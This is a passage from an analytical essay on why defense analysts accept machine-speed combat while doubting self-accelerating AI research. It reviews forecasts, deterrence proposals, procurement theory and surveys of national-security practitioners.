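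Mitre was close to the skeptics on what a country should do. He told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than being the first to invent it, and cited a 2010 book by Horowitz. Mitre and the skeptics relied on the same argument from Horowitz, though they disagreed about how much attention AGI deserves.

RAND's position did not depend on predicting when AGI would arrive. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd called the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". RAND also ran exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a US response. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, similarly concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Armies prepare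 for many wars they don't expect, so preparing for AGI shows only that an organization thinks it is possible.

Donors who have long worried about advanced AI, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, funded some of RAND's work on AGI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. The collection of papers it published in September 2025 supports that to some extent, since several contributors disagreed with the donors' usual fears.

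### Dates from 2027 to 2055

RAND and Perry World House jointly commissioned the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), whose editors included Mitre and Horowitz. Kreps, Brundage and the other contributors could define AGI as they liked, and their estimates of when it would arrive differed by decades.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, expected the fastest progress. He predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He based this on the past decade, in which more data and computing power had repeatedly worked better than hand-coded knowledge. He also thought that models that learn by trial and error could surpass people wherever they get clear feedback, as AlphaGo had. He expected the pace of change to then increase, because AI that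 was faster than people would contribute to innovation.

Brundage also accepted the combat-speed thesis. He expected slow procurement, aversion to risk and a bias toward human control to hold armies back, but only until being slower than a rival became intolerable. He listed flash war among the likely crises. He is one of the clearest examples of a writer who accepts both claims, though he came to defense questions from an AI company. One of his forecasts has already proved wrong. He thought AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, but in 2026 GPT-6 still failed debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers could solve.

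Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away and argued that the world would be safer if it came sooner. She thought the long wait was the most dangerous period, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it. She compared it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thought AGI itself might calm such crises by showing leaders how a rival would interpret their next move.

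Kreps assumed that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results and signs of how much computing each company used. She did not discuss AI that improves AI, which would undermine that assumption. A company could run automated researchers on computers it already owns. If they made progress ten times faster than normal, test results three months old would be as outdated as results two and a half years old are at the normal pace. A quick arrival might then increase the uncertainty that she wanted speed to remove.

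Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expected AGI in the early to mid-2030s, and they expected the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, so that none would lead long enough to reshape the world. Their conclusion holds only if takeoff is slow or the competitors are very close. A six-month lead is short at AI's current rate of improvement, but at ten times that rate the leader would make five years' worth of today's progress before the follower reached the leader's starting point.

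Vaynman and Volpe proposed an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would mark military AI with special hardware or watermarks so that others could tell it from civilian AI. Without such marks, an inspector would have to examine both military and commercial secrets to check any agreement. The marks might help with drones, but they would do little about automated AI research, which could take place in a civilian data center without breaking any rule about weapons.

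Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, included the ability to self-improve in his definition of AGI, so his forecast also addressed the research-speed thesis, which the other contributors mostly avoided. He did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that economies and armies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. But he thought leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress mattered more than the actual rate. A government that expects to lose the race might attack its rival's data centers, power supply or researchers even if an intelligence explosion is impossible.

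Mueller therefore advised Washington not to oversell AGI's military potential while the United States was ahead and China was anxious. He admitted that the government has little influence over this compared with companies that need to excite investors.

### Fearon on coin flips and submarines

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, said his argument did not depend critically on when AGI arrives. He asked what systems far more intelligent than people could do against a country with nuclear weapons.

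Fearon objected first to a style of argument he called "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argued that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy it everywhere at once. He therefore looked for things that no amount of intelligence could do. AGI could not predict which of two routes an army will take if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, or know in advance whether a complicated operation will work when nobody can rehearse it.

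A surprise attack on a nuclear power is that kind of operation, because the attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. If success takes 1,000 independent steps and each has a 99.9 percent chance of working, the attack succeeds only 37 percent of the time. A well-planned attack would have some backups, but the defender can cheaply add steps by building decoys or keeping control systems off the internet. Fearon relayed a suggestion that, if AI ever makes submarines easy to find at sea, countries could put missile submarines in large inland lakes, where the ships that hunt them couldn't go.

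Missile defense has a similar weakness, since a country can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Fearon noted that smugglers get huge amounts of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and he thought a frightened government might smuggle in small nuclear bombs the same way.

Fearon did not think a great lead in wealth would change this either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. He compared earlier wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of disaster. A poor country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a rich one. This is a direct answer to Aschenbrenner, who expected the winner of the AI race to have the kind of advantage the coalition had in 1991 over Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons.

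Fearon also doubted that better ideas would quickly produce better military forces. Even an excellent design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions" before any drone flies, and the military must then learn to use the swarm. People and organizations disagree about such decisions, and greater intelligence alone can't settle what they should want.

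The argument is strongest for countries that already have secure nuclear forces and gives little reassurance to those without them. Fearon accepted that whoever first uses AGI well on the battlefield might seize less important territory. Timing also matters more than he allowed, because hiding warheads and moving submarines takes years, and a defender who starts late could be exposed for a while. But the attacker would also need time to build its new weapons before it could exploit this.

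Fearon expected the worst effects to come from individuals and small groups who might use AI to design diseases or spread distrust. His argument is compatible with Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI progress would accelerate, but he denied that the winner could safely disarm Russia or China.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the research-speed thesis as the starting point for policy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Wang headed Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They imagined a laboratory with 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Together the copies would do the work of a million researchers, the same number as Mitre's programmers. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, they argued, a decade of AI development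 would fit into a year.

A country close to that point would frighten its rivals, who might hack its training runs or eventually bomb its data centers. The three writers thought this threat could keep the peace, and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Although they believed in a fast takeoff, they opposed a government crash program to build superintelligence. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they warned that an American bid for exclusive control could provoke fierce retaliation from China, possibly a cyberattack.

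The plan depends on rivals noticing in time. If AI research runs at ten times the normal pace, a government that debates for six weeks gives the other side more than a year of normal progress. Its leaders would be a little like a warship's crew, under pressure to decide before they understand what they are seeing, though they would have weeks rather than seconds.

Mueller raised other difficulties. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous is hard to deter, and much sabotage can be hidden or denied. A government that is losing the race may also be willing to sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to cripple the leader's. Deterrence of this kind works only if each side's industry stays vulnerable, but the American industry is large, dispersed and mostly private, so the government could not easily keep it vulnerable even if it wanted to.

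Schmidt soon changed his emphasis. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu published an opinion article in *The New York Times* arguing, as Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes it, that people should stop obsessing over AGI. Horowitz and Kahn noticed that he had still thought AI was underhyped at the start of that summer. The change may be smaller than it looks. He had already opposed a crash program in March, and a person can think both that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the country is neglecting more ordinary uses of AI. But someone who expected a decade of progress in a single year soon would find it hard to call attention to that prospect an obsession.

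### Zweibelson changes his estimate

Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer who writes on military theory, changed his dates by much more. In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), he thought a superintelligent "singleton" was "decades if not centuries away", though he allowed that it might come sooner. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single authority that makes the highest decisions for a whole civilization. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Zweibelson expected AGI in a decade or less. Marine Corps University Press published both articles.

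Zweibelson's account of how AGI would arrive is close to Good's, with copying added. He imagined an AI that could take a month to write a doctoral dissertation as good as a person's. It would make 1,000 copies of itself, which would write 1,000 dissertations in the same month and use the findings to improve the AI. Before long, it might produce a million dissertations in a week, then in a day, and then in an hour.

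Going from a week to an hour is a speedup of 168 times, and he did not say where the computers for it would come from or how many of the dissertations would help to build a better AI. Most doctoral work would not help with that. In chemistry or biology, students also have to wait for experiments, and a thousand copies of a student would have to wait too. Economists who study the question spend most of their effort on these limits. His evidence for recent progress was largely test scores, such as the 44.4 percent that Grok 4 reached, using tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Answering such questions is a different skill from doing research. He also drew on Aschenbrenner, so his forecast is not independent support for the same claim.

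Zweibelson joined the claims about machine speed in combat and in AI research more completely than anyone else. He had already written that human operators were falling off the loop. In the story that opens the 2026 article, an American and a Chinese AGI spend the late 2020s producing scientific advances, and in May 2030 they fight. Western governments have barred AGIs from harming people, and the machines fight each other invisibly. Within hours the war wrecks nearly all advanced technology, and the survivors can't tell which side won. Zweibelson called this a "phantasmal war". The idea extends the battlefield singularity from the tempo of a fight to the meaning of the whole war, and it depends on machines that first made themselves more capable.

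Zweibelson sorted opinions about AI into "boomers", who deny where it is heading, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who hope to manage it. These labels describe temperament, although the disagreement is about evidence. Someone who expects diminishing returns to research is making an estimate, as Epoch AI did, and may be right. Zweibelson did admit that delays and bottlenecks might keep AI from reaching AGI.

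### Committees, deadlines and a workshop

American politicians had begun to talk about AGI before most of these analysts wrote. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that the latest prediction put AGI one to three years away. Later that year, the bipartisan commission that reviews relations with China called for an effort to build it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 avoided mentioning AGI explicitly, as Horowitz and Kahn observed, but favored the data centers and advanced models that would lead to it.

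Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre, introduced a bill in July 2025 requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI. Congress included a version of it in the defense authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, to study the technologies that might lead to AGI and prepare policies for adopting and controlling such systems. This put RAND's position into law, since Congress could support a committee to consider an intelligence explosion without believing one would happen.

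The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy was mostly about adoption. The Pentagon aimed to give military users new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of imperfectly aligned systems. Scharre had described the department in October 2025 as five or perhaps ten years behind the leading edge, and the 30-day target was an attempt to cut part of that delay to a month. The target covers only access to models, though, and access alone does not change how the military fights.

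CSET addressed the research-speed thesis more directly than any of these. It held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and published the findings in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*. The participants disagreed about how far automation would go, largely because they had different assumptions about how AI research works. One person may see the work as a long series of tasks that machines will take over one by one, while another may think it depends on a few kinds of insight that machines lack. Both can treat the same rise in AI-written code as evidence for their view.

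That may be one reason why the 2026 measurements have had so little visible effect on the defense debate. Schmidt changed his emphasis and Zweibelson changed his dates before Anthropic reported its figures for May and August 2026, so those figures caused neither change. Most of the other texts date from 2025, so they can't show how their authors would judge the new evidence.

Scharre's view on whether AI research will speed itself up is unclear. His 2018 book *Army of None* includes a chapter on superintelligent machines, and in October 2025 he was sure that AI would get better at software engineering, but neither amounts to a forecast that AI research will accelerate itself.

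In the table, "silent" means that the author took no position in the works discussed here, though they may have taken one elsewhere. Horowitz comes closest to the supposed pattern of accepting machine speed in combat but doubting it in AI research. Several others accepted it in combat but did not address it in AI research.

| Accepts | Author | Combat at machine speed | AI research speeding itself up |
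|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Brundage | Expects automated warfare, fears flash war | Expects AI to quicken innovation |
| Both | Zweibelson | Sees people falling off the loop | Expects self-improving AGI within about a decade |
| Research, and combat in part | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Favor more AI in military command | Treat it as a basis for policy |
| Combat | Allen and Husain | Accept | Silent |
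| Combat | Adams | Accepts | Came close in 1998, with people still doing the research |
| Combat | Scharre | Accepts, over decades for armies and sooner in cyber operations | No clear position |
| Combat | Horowitz | Takes it seriously | Doubts that AGI is near |
| Neither | Lindsay | Denies that machines can run the full loop | Puts the chance of AGI near zero |
| Neither | Hunter and Bowen | Deny that machines can command | See no known route to general AI |
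| Unclear | Mitre | Silent | Calls AGI plausible, silent on the pace of research |
| Unclear | Kreps | Expects less time in crises, silent on removing people | Silent, with AGI in 15 to 30 years |
| Unclear | Mueller | Silent | Places self-improving AGI in the 2030s or later |
| Unclear | Vaynman and Volpe | Expect AI to help with battlefield decisions | Expect AGI in the 2030s and no decisive lead |
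| Unclear | Fearon | Silent on removing people | Takes no side, denies that it would undo nuclear deterrence |

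## Why machine speed is accepted in combat and doubted in research

A dozen or so published authors do not reliably represent a whole profession. Surveys of larger groups suggest that the contrast between accepting machine speed in combat and doubting it in AI research is weaker than it appears in the published debate.

### What practitioners expect

For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those had served in the Defense Department. When asked to pick their three biggest worries about military AI, 62 percent included AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders can control, making it the highest-ranked worry.

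The same people expected AI to advance quickly. Their median best guess for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median date for AI that significantly surpasses people in every field was 2038, although 20 respondents thought this would never happen.

In the sample, 62 percent put the speed of decisions in machine-speed combat among their top worries, and 80 percent expected AGI by 2035, which was less than ten years away. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42 percent held both views.

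Neither answer matches the two theses exactly. A person can rank fast combat as a serious danger without expecting it soon, and can expect AGI in 2032 because companies keep buying computers rather than because AI improves itself. The closest thing to a question about self-acceleration concerned the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The median answer was about five years, whereas the equivalent step in *AI 2027* takes months. Five years is short compared with the 76 years between AI's founding as a field in 1956 and the respondents' date for AGI, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

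The sample probably leans toward people who take advanced AI seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, recruited through its own contacts. Its funder, the Future of Life Institute, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Recent news also changed some answers. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said in the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that many respondents had revised their predictions in the last few months. The attack on Hugging Face was not the cause, because it became public just after the survey closed (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

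The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, a larger survey of 447 geostrategists and forecasters in late 2025, had similar results. According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 58 percent of them expected AGI by 2036, and the group also expected armies to use AI on the battlefield without human involvement in the decision.

Serving officers may be more skeptical, at least about combat. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) had nearly 100 American officers each rate nine randomly generated descriptions of AI-enhanced weapons. He found that they questioned the merits of fighting alongside machines in a hypothetical war with a near-equal power. He measured trust rather than expectations, and an officer who distrusts autonomous weapons may still expect an enemy to force his own side to use them.

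None of these surveys shows how many people accept one thesis and doubt the other. A better survey would ask the same officers both when they expect machines to make most decisions in a battle between major powers and whether they expect AI to speed up AI research without extra people or computers.

Some officials have already acted on the research-speed thesis. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and some of its officials believed that a self-improving system could soon be possible, according to reporting relayed by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter. Farrell guessed that this belief was the policy's most important support. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall urged the Defense Department to prepare for AGI. Even Lindsay, who puts the chance of AGI near zero, wrote that defense intellectuals widely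 share the fears in *AI 2027*.

The forecast dates weaken the contrast further. Paul Scharre thinks it will take armies decades to fight with swarms along a whole front, whereas the median respondent to the 2026 survey expects AGI in six years. If both are right, AI will match people at most kinds of thinking long before hyperwar begins on land.

The contrast seems overstated, judging from these surveys and dates, though no defense author discussed here makes that point. Two things still need explaining. Defense analysts have written a great deal about machine speed in combat and very little about it in research, and a few of them, such as Horowitz and Lindsay, do doubt that AI is about to leap ahead.

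### Precedent

Scharre begins his account of future war with the automatic defenses that navies have used since the 1980s. The Phalanx gun already fires by itself, but nobody has yet seen an AI research program keep accelerating without more people or computers. Analysts might reasonably trust the claim about combat because it has a working example. This is also an inference, since Scharre uses the example only to make fast combat believable, not to cast doubt on machine speed in AI research.

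More than four decades after the US Navy began fitting Phalanx, machines still control the shooting mainly in the same narrow kind of defense, as Scharre told Rodriguez. Automatic defenses show that machines can decide to fire without people, but their history suggests that competition pushes people out of that decision only weakly, or very slowly.

The lack of a precedent is also a poor guide to whether a threshold can be crossed. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. They had good reason to expect it to work, because they had built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite and measured how far each fell short of sustaining a reaction.

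Cunningham and colleagues attempted a much cruder measurement of this kind when they estimated how far AI's effect on research productivity fell short of what sustained acceleration would need. Fermi had a physical theory that predicted what would happen above the threshold, while economists have only a simple model of research and a few years of data, so the lack of a working example should count for more in their case than in his. It still counts for less than it did in 2017, when Allen and Husain wrote, because AI now writes most of the code at one AI company.

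### What each claim needs to be true

A single missile that arrives before the crew can decide how to respond is enough to show that a ship's defense needs machine speed. Any advantage in reaction time helps, and a larger one helps more. An intelligence explosion needs both machine speed and returns to research high enough for progress to compound. Someone could consistently be nearly certain that the ship needs machine speed and give an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance.

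The argument about returns to research is a very good reason to treat the claims differently, but it came from economists and AI researchers, and defense analysts hardly ever give it. Horowitz and Kahn argued from the faults of GPT-5 and the vagueness of AGI, and Lindsay argued that machines can't care about anything. The argument about returns may be what a careful skeptic should say, but it probably does little to explain what most skeptics in defense believe.

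It can also be unfair to the research-speed thesis. Each thesis has a modest form and a strong one:

| | Modest form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | Some fights are too fast for people to decide | People lose their place in most decisions of a war |
| Research | Automation makes AI progress several times faster for a while | Each improvement makes the next one come sooner |

Phalanx proves only the modest claim about combat. The strong claim also requires machines that can make sense of confusing situations, armed forces that buy them in large numbers, and leaders who agree to let them decide. If each were 70 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three would be about one in three. Someone who accepts hyperwar because of Phalanx but dismisses faster AI research because runaway growth sounds implausible is comparing the modest claim about combat with the strongest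 claim about research.

### Enemies and competitors

Robert Work and Scharre both cite rivalry as their reason for expecting machine speed in combat, and the American public seems to reason similarly. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48 percent opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed when people were asked to imagine that another country was developing them.

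Competing laboratories put some of the same pressure on one another. Miles Brundage argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this was already visible in the commercial sector. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported that in August 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The signatures suggest that many insiders doubt any company would slow down alone, though they don't show that research is accelerating.

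The pressure on a laboratory is much weaker, however, because it can recover from a delay, while a crew that takes 30 seconds to decide when it has 25 cannot. Suppose one company takes ten weeks over each round of research, including a week to check the results, while its competitor skips the check and takes nine. After a year, the careful company is nearly six weeks behind. It may lose customers, but it can catch up by hiring people, buying computers or copying published ideas.

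Six weeks would matter far more if research were accelerating, because each week would then contain more progress. But strong rivalry between laboratories would then be partly a result of the research-speed thesis, so it can't also be evidence for it. Competition can persuade a captain to switch on a gun that already works. It can also persuade a company to automate its researchers' work and pay for more computers, but it can't make the next discovery easier to find.

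Rivalry also makes combat harder to automate. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, pointed out in 1950 that a scientist's opponent is nature, which is hard to understand but doesn't bluff. A general's opponent does bluff, so Johnson's worries about falsified data and enemies who invent new rules apply to war but hardly at all to a program that tests whether a change makes a model cheaper to train. An enemy gives armed forces a stronger reason to want machine speed than a competitor gives a laboratory, but also makes the machines less likely to do the job well.

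### Years of watching procurement

Defense analysts have watched many promising technologies fail to reach the troops, and several give this as their reason for caution. Officials call the gap between a good prototype and a system in service the "valley of death". According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, projects from cloud computing to swarming drones have failed there. When their survey asked what holds back military AI, about a quarter of the answers were slow, outdated procurement, and one respondent blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control".

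Horowitz turned this kind of experience into a theory in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which explains why some armed forces adopt major innovations and others don't. A force needs money, especially if the equipment is expensive and has no civilian use. It also needs what he called organizational capital, the ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. He judged this by how much the force spends on experiments, how broadly it defines its main job, and how long it has gone without a shake-up. The last matters because old organizations tend to defend the methods that made them successful. Money and organizational capital together make up the force's adoption capacity.

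Nuclear weapons were expensive but required relatively little reorganization. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, which Horowitz attributed to their settled ways of working. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganization. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War it had lost its lead to the American and Japanese navies, which had found better ways to use carriers.

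Horowitz's theory predicts who will adopt an innovation once somebody has shown that it works, and how the balance of power will shift as a result. It does not predict how soon anyone will invent the next one. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a long delay between a breakthrough in AI and a better army, but no reason to doubt that the breakthrough will happen.

AI laboratories also adopt AI, though, when they give AI tools to their own researchers. Horowitz wrote about armed forces, but if his measures apply to companies, these laboratories should adopt AI faster than almost anyone. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, spends heavily on experiments, and doesn't need Congress's approval to change its software. By its own figures, it handed most of its coding to AI in well under two years, while Scharre says the US military is years behind the leading edge.

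Experience with procurement is therefore a reason to doubt that hyperwar is close, and Scharre uses it that way. This runs against the supposed contrast, in which analysts expect machine speed in combat but doubt it in research. The same experience might still cause doubt about AI research if people who have spent their careers around slow organizations assume that every organization is slow, but that is a guess about psychology.

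Slow adoption would also make faster research more troubling for a government. A military that takes five years to field new software is now five years behind the latest technology. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace, the same delay would leave it behind by the equivalent of 50 years of progress at today's pace. A rival with the same delay would have no advantage, but one that cut its delay to four years would gain a lead equivalent to ten years of today's progress.

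### Writing only about narrow AI

Elsa Kania used "AI" to mean narrow AI, and Johnson explicitly limited his argument to it. Their stated choice of subject explains why they don't discuss AI research. Others seem to have made the same choice without stating it, so in their case this explanation is an inference.

The choice also affects what researchers ask. Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* between April and June 2026, on behalf of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The experts thought that loss of control of autonomous systems and mistakes caused by rushed decisions made war between great powers more likely. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, described the best AI as having "advanced considerably" by 2035, but included no questions about when AGI would arrive or whether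 AI would help to improve itself.

That omission matters for one of the main results. About 46 percent of the experts thought only two or three countries or companies would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54 percent expected dozens. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal said the split probably reflected disagreement about whether more data and computing will keep improving AI reliably. An intelligence explosion would affect the answer at least as much, because a company with automated researchers might get far ahead of all the others. The survey can't show how many experts considered this.

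A narrow scope suits an article about weapons an army could buy in the next five years, but it works less well for forecasts that cover decades. Someone who thinks hyperwar on land is 30 years away has to assume something about the AI of the 2050s. If they assume it will be a somewhat better version of today's narrow AI, they are predicting that research will go fairly slowly.

### Who is making the claim

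Both claims have promoters who stand to profit from them, including Husain and Aschenbrenner, and Lindsay cited financial motives as one reason for his doubt. Some respondents to the 2026 survey agreed, and one told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that companies would keep manipulating the definitions of AGI and superintelligence "to create hype for investment".

How much to discount a seller's claim depends on how likely the seller would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a company would announce that its technology is about to change everything 95 percent of the time if that were true, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought the claim was 50 percent likely to be true should raise that estimate only to about 54 percent after hearing the announcement. Suppose instead that the claim came from an independent expert, who would make it 80 percent of the time if it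 were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. The listener should then go from 50 percent to about 73 percent.

This discount applies to a person's word but not to an argument that others can check. Readers can calculate how soon a missile will arrive without trusting Husain, and can see that a laboratory could copy an automated researcher without trusting Aschenbrenner. The discount should be larger for figures that only the seller can produce, such as Palantir's count of Maven users or Anthropic's estimate of how much research its AI does, and smaller for admissions that hurt the seller, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 still failed some of its debugging problems.

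Commercial motives therefore do little to explain why anyone would believe one claim and doubt the other. The same companies increasingly sell AI for both combat and research. Maven, for example, used Anthropic's Claude. Skeptics also have interests, because if adoption decides who wins, people who understand armies and procurement remain the experts to consult.

The speaker's background may matter more than the money, though this is also an inference. Defense readers heard about hyperwar from Allen, a retired general, and about the intelligence explosion mainly from philosophers, bloggers and young researchers. Allen's experience is good evidence about how a headquarters works but weak evidence about how fast software will improve, while the reverse is true of a laboratory researcher's experience. The difference in background may be shrinking. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who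 was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, co-wrote the foreword to the 2026 survey, which warns that people close to the technology can't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible in time.

### Applying the objections to both claims

Skeptics of the intelligence explosion often point to bottlenecks such as computing and training time. The same objection applies to hyperwar, where missiles still need time to fly. It may even be stronger there, because deciding faster never shortens the flight, whereas AI research can reduce the computing that the next experiment needs. The objection fails for the last-second defense of a ship, where making the decision can take all the time the crew has.

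Slow adoption of new technology is a good reason to doubt predictions of hyperwar, but a weak reason to doubt that AI will speed up research, because laboratories adopt their own tools quickly. It is also a reason to doubt that faster research would soon give a country better armed forces, and Aschenbrenner's argument relies on robot factories to overcome this objection.

Horowitz and Kahn also objected that nobody can say what counts as AGI. Hyperwar has the same problem, because a warship arguably meets Allen and Husain's definition for a few minutes whenever its crew switches on the automatic mode. Depending on how the definition is read, hyperwar became possible in 1980 or may still be decades away. Anyone who rejects forecasts of AGI because the term is vague should object equally to forecasts of hyperwar.

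The complaint that AI makes things up is more serious in combat than in research. Suppose a system proposes improvements to a training program and only one in ten works. If the proposals are independent and the laboratory has a reliable test, 50 attempts give it a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one improvement, and it can discard the failures. A missile battery that is wrong nine times out of ten would be a disaster, because it can't take back a shot. Unreliable AI may therefore be useful in research years before anyone should let it command a battle. Research loses this advantage when testing takes a lot of compute, as with a change that helps only very large models.

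### Removing the slow person from a laboratory

The argument for hyperwar is based on the time people need to see, understand and decide, and researchers need that time too. Suppose an experiment takes ten minutes, and a researcher needs another 50 to study the result and choose the next one. She completes eight in an eight-hour day. Software that chose the next experiment in one minute could complete about 130 in 24 hours on the same computer, or 16 times as many. A well-run laboratory would gain less, because it would already be running other people's experiments while she is thinking or asleep.

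With large models, removing the human researcher saves almost no time. If a training run takes three months and she needs two days to decide what to do next, automating the decision saves about 2 percent of the time. Her delay matters as little as an officer's delay in approving an attack on a building, which can't move. So a laboratory could automate the small experiments and let people keep making the decisions about large ones.

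The argument therefore applies to much of AI research. Software can already do some research tasks faster than people, and a company gains by using it. Anthropic's figures suggest that its people are already moving from in the loop to on the loop for some of that work. The claim that a slower rival must give in applies least well, because a company usually has weeks or months to respond.

Even completely removing people from experiments would establish only the modest form of the research-speed thesis, because it would make research faster only once. Any further acceleration has to come from the discoveries themselves.

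Horowitz passes this test fairly well. In *When Speed Kills* he did not predict that machine speed would soon take over war, and his doubts about AGI rest partly on delays he would expect in any army. An analyst who expects hyperwar soon because people are too slow, but expects no speedup from automating AI research, would have a harder time. They would need to show that research decisions are much harder to automate than combat decisions, even though a laboratory can usually repeat an experiment and nobody in it is trying to deceive the machine.

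### Which explanations matter most

The best reason for treating the two claims differently is that the strong form of the research-speed thesis, an intelligence explosion, requires returns to AI research above a certain threshold, and published estimates fall on both sides of it. Someone who is sure that machines should defend ships can therefore reasonably doubt an intelligence explosion, but this is no reason to doubt that automation would make AI research faster for a few years.

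The scope of defense analysts' writing better explains their apparent doubt about machine speed in AI research. Most of them wrote about weapons and narrow AI, and readers have probably mistaken some of their silence on the subject for doubt. The surveys are flawed, but they also suggest that many practitioners both expect rapid progress in AI and fear machine-speed combat.

Experience with procurement deserves the next most weight, because it explains why the real skeptics write so much about adoption. It supports their doubts about quick military results much better than doubts about the research itself. Rivalry helps explain why people find the combat claim convincing, but that claim still depends on machines being able to understand a fight against an enemy who is trying to fool them. Precedent deserves less weight each year as laboratories automate more of their work. Commercial motives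 deserve very little, since they give reason to suspect both claims.
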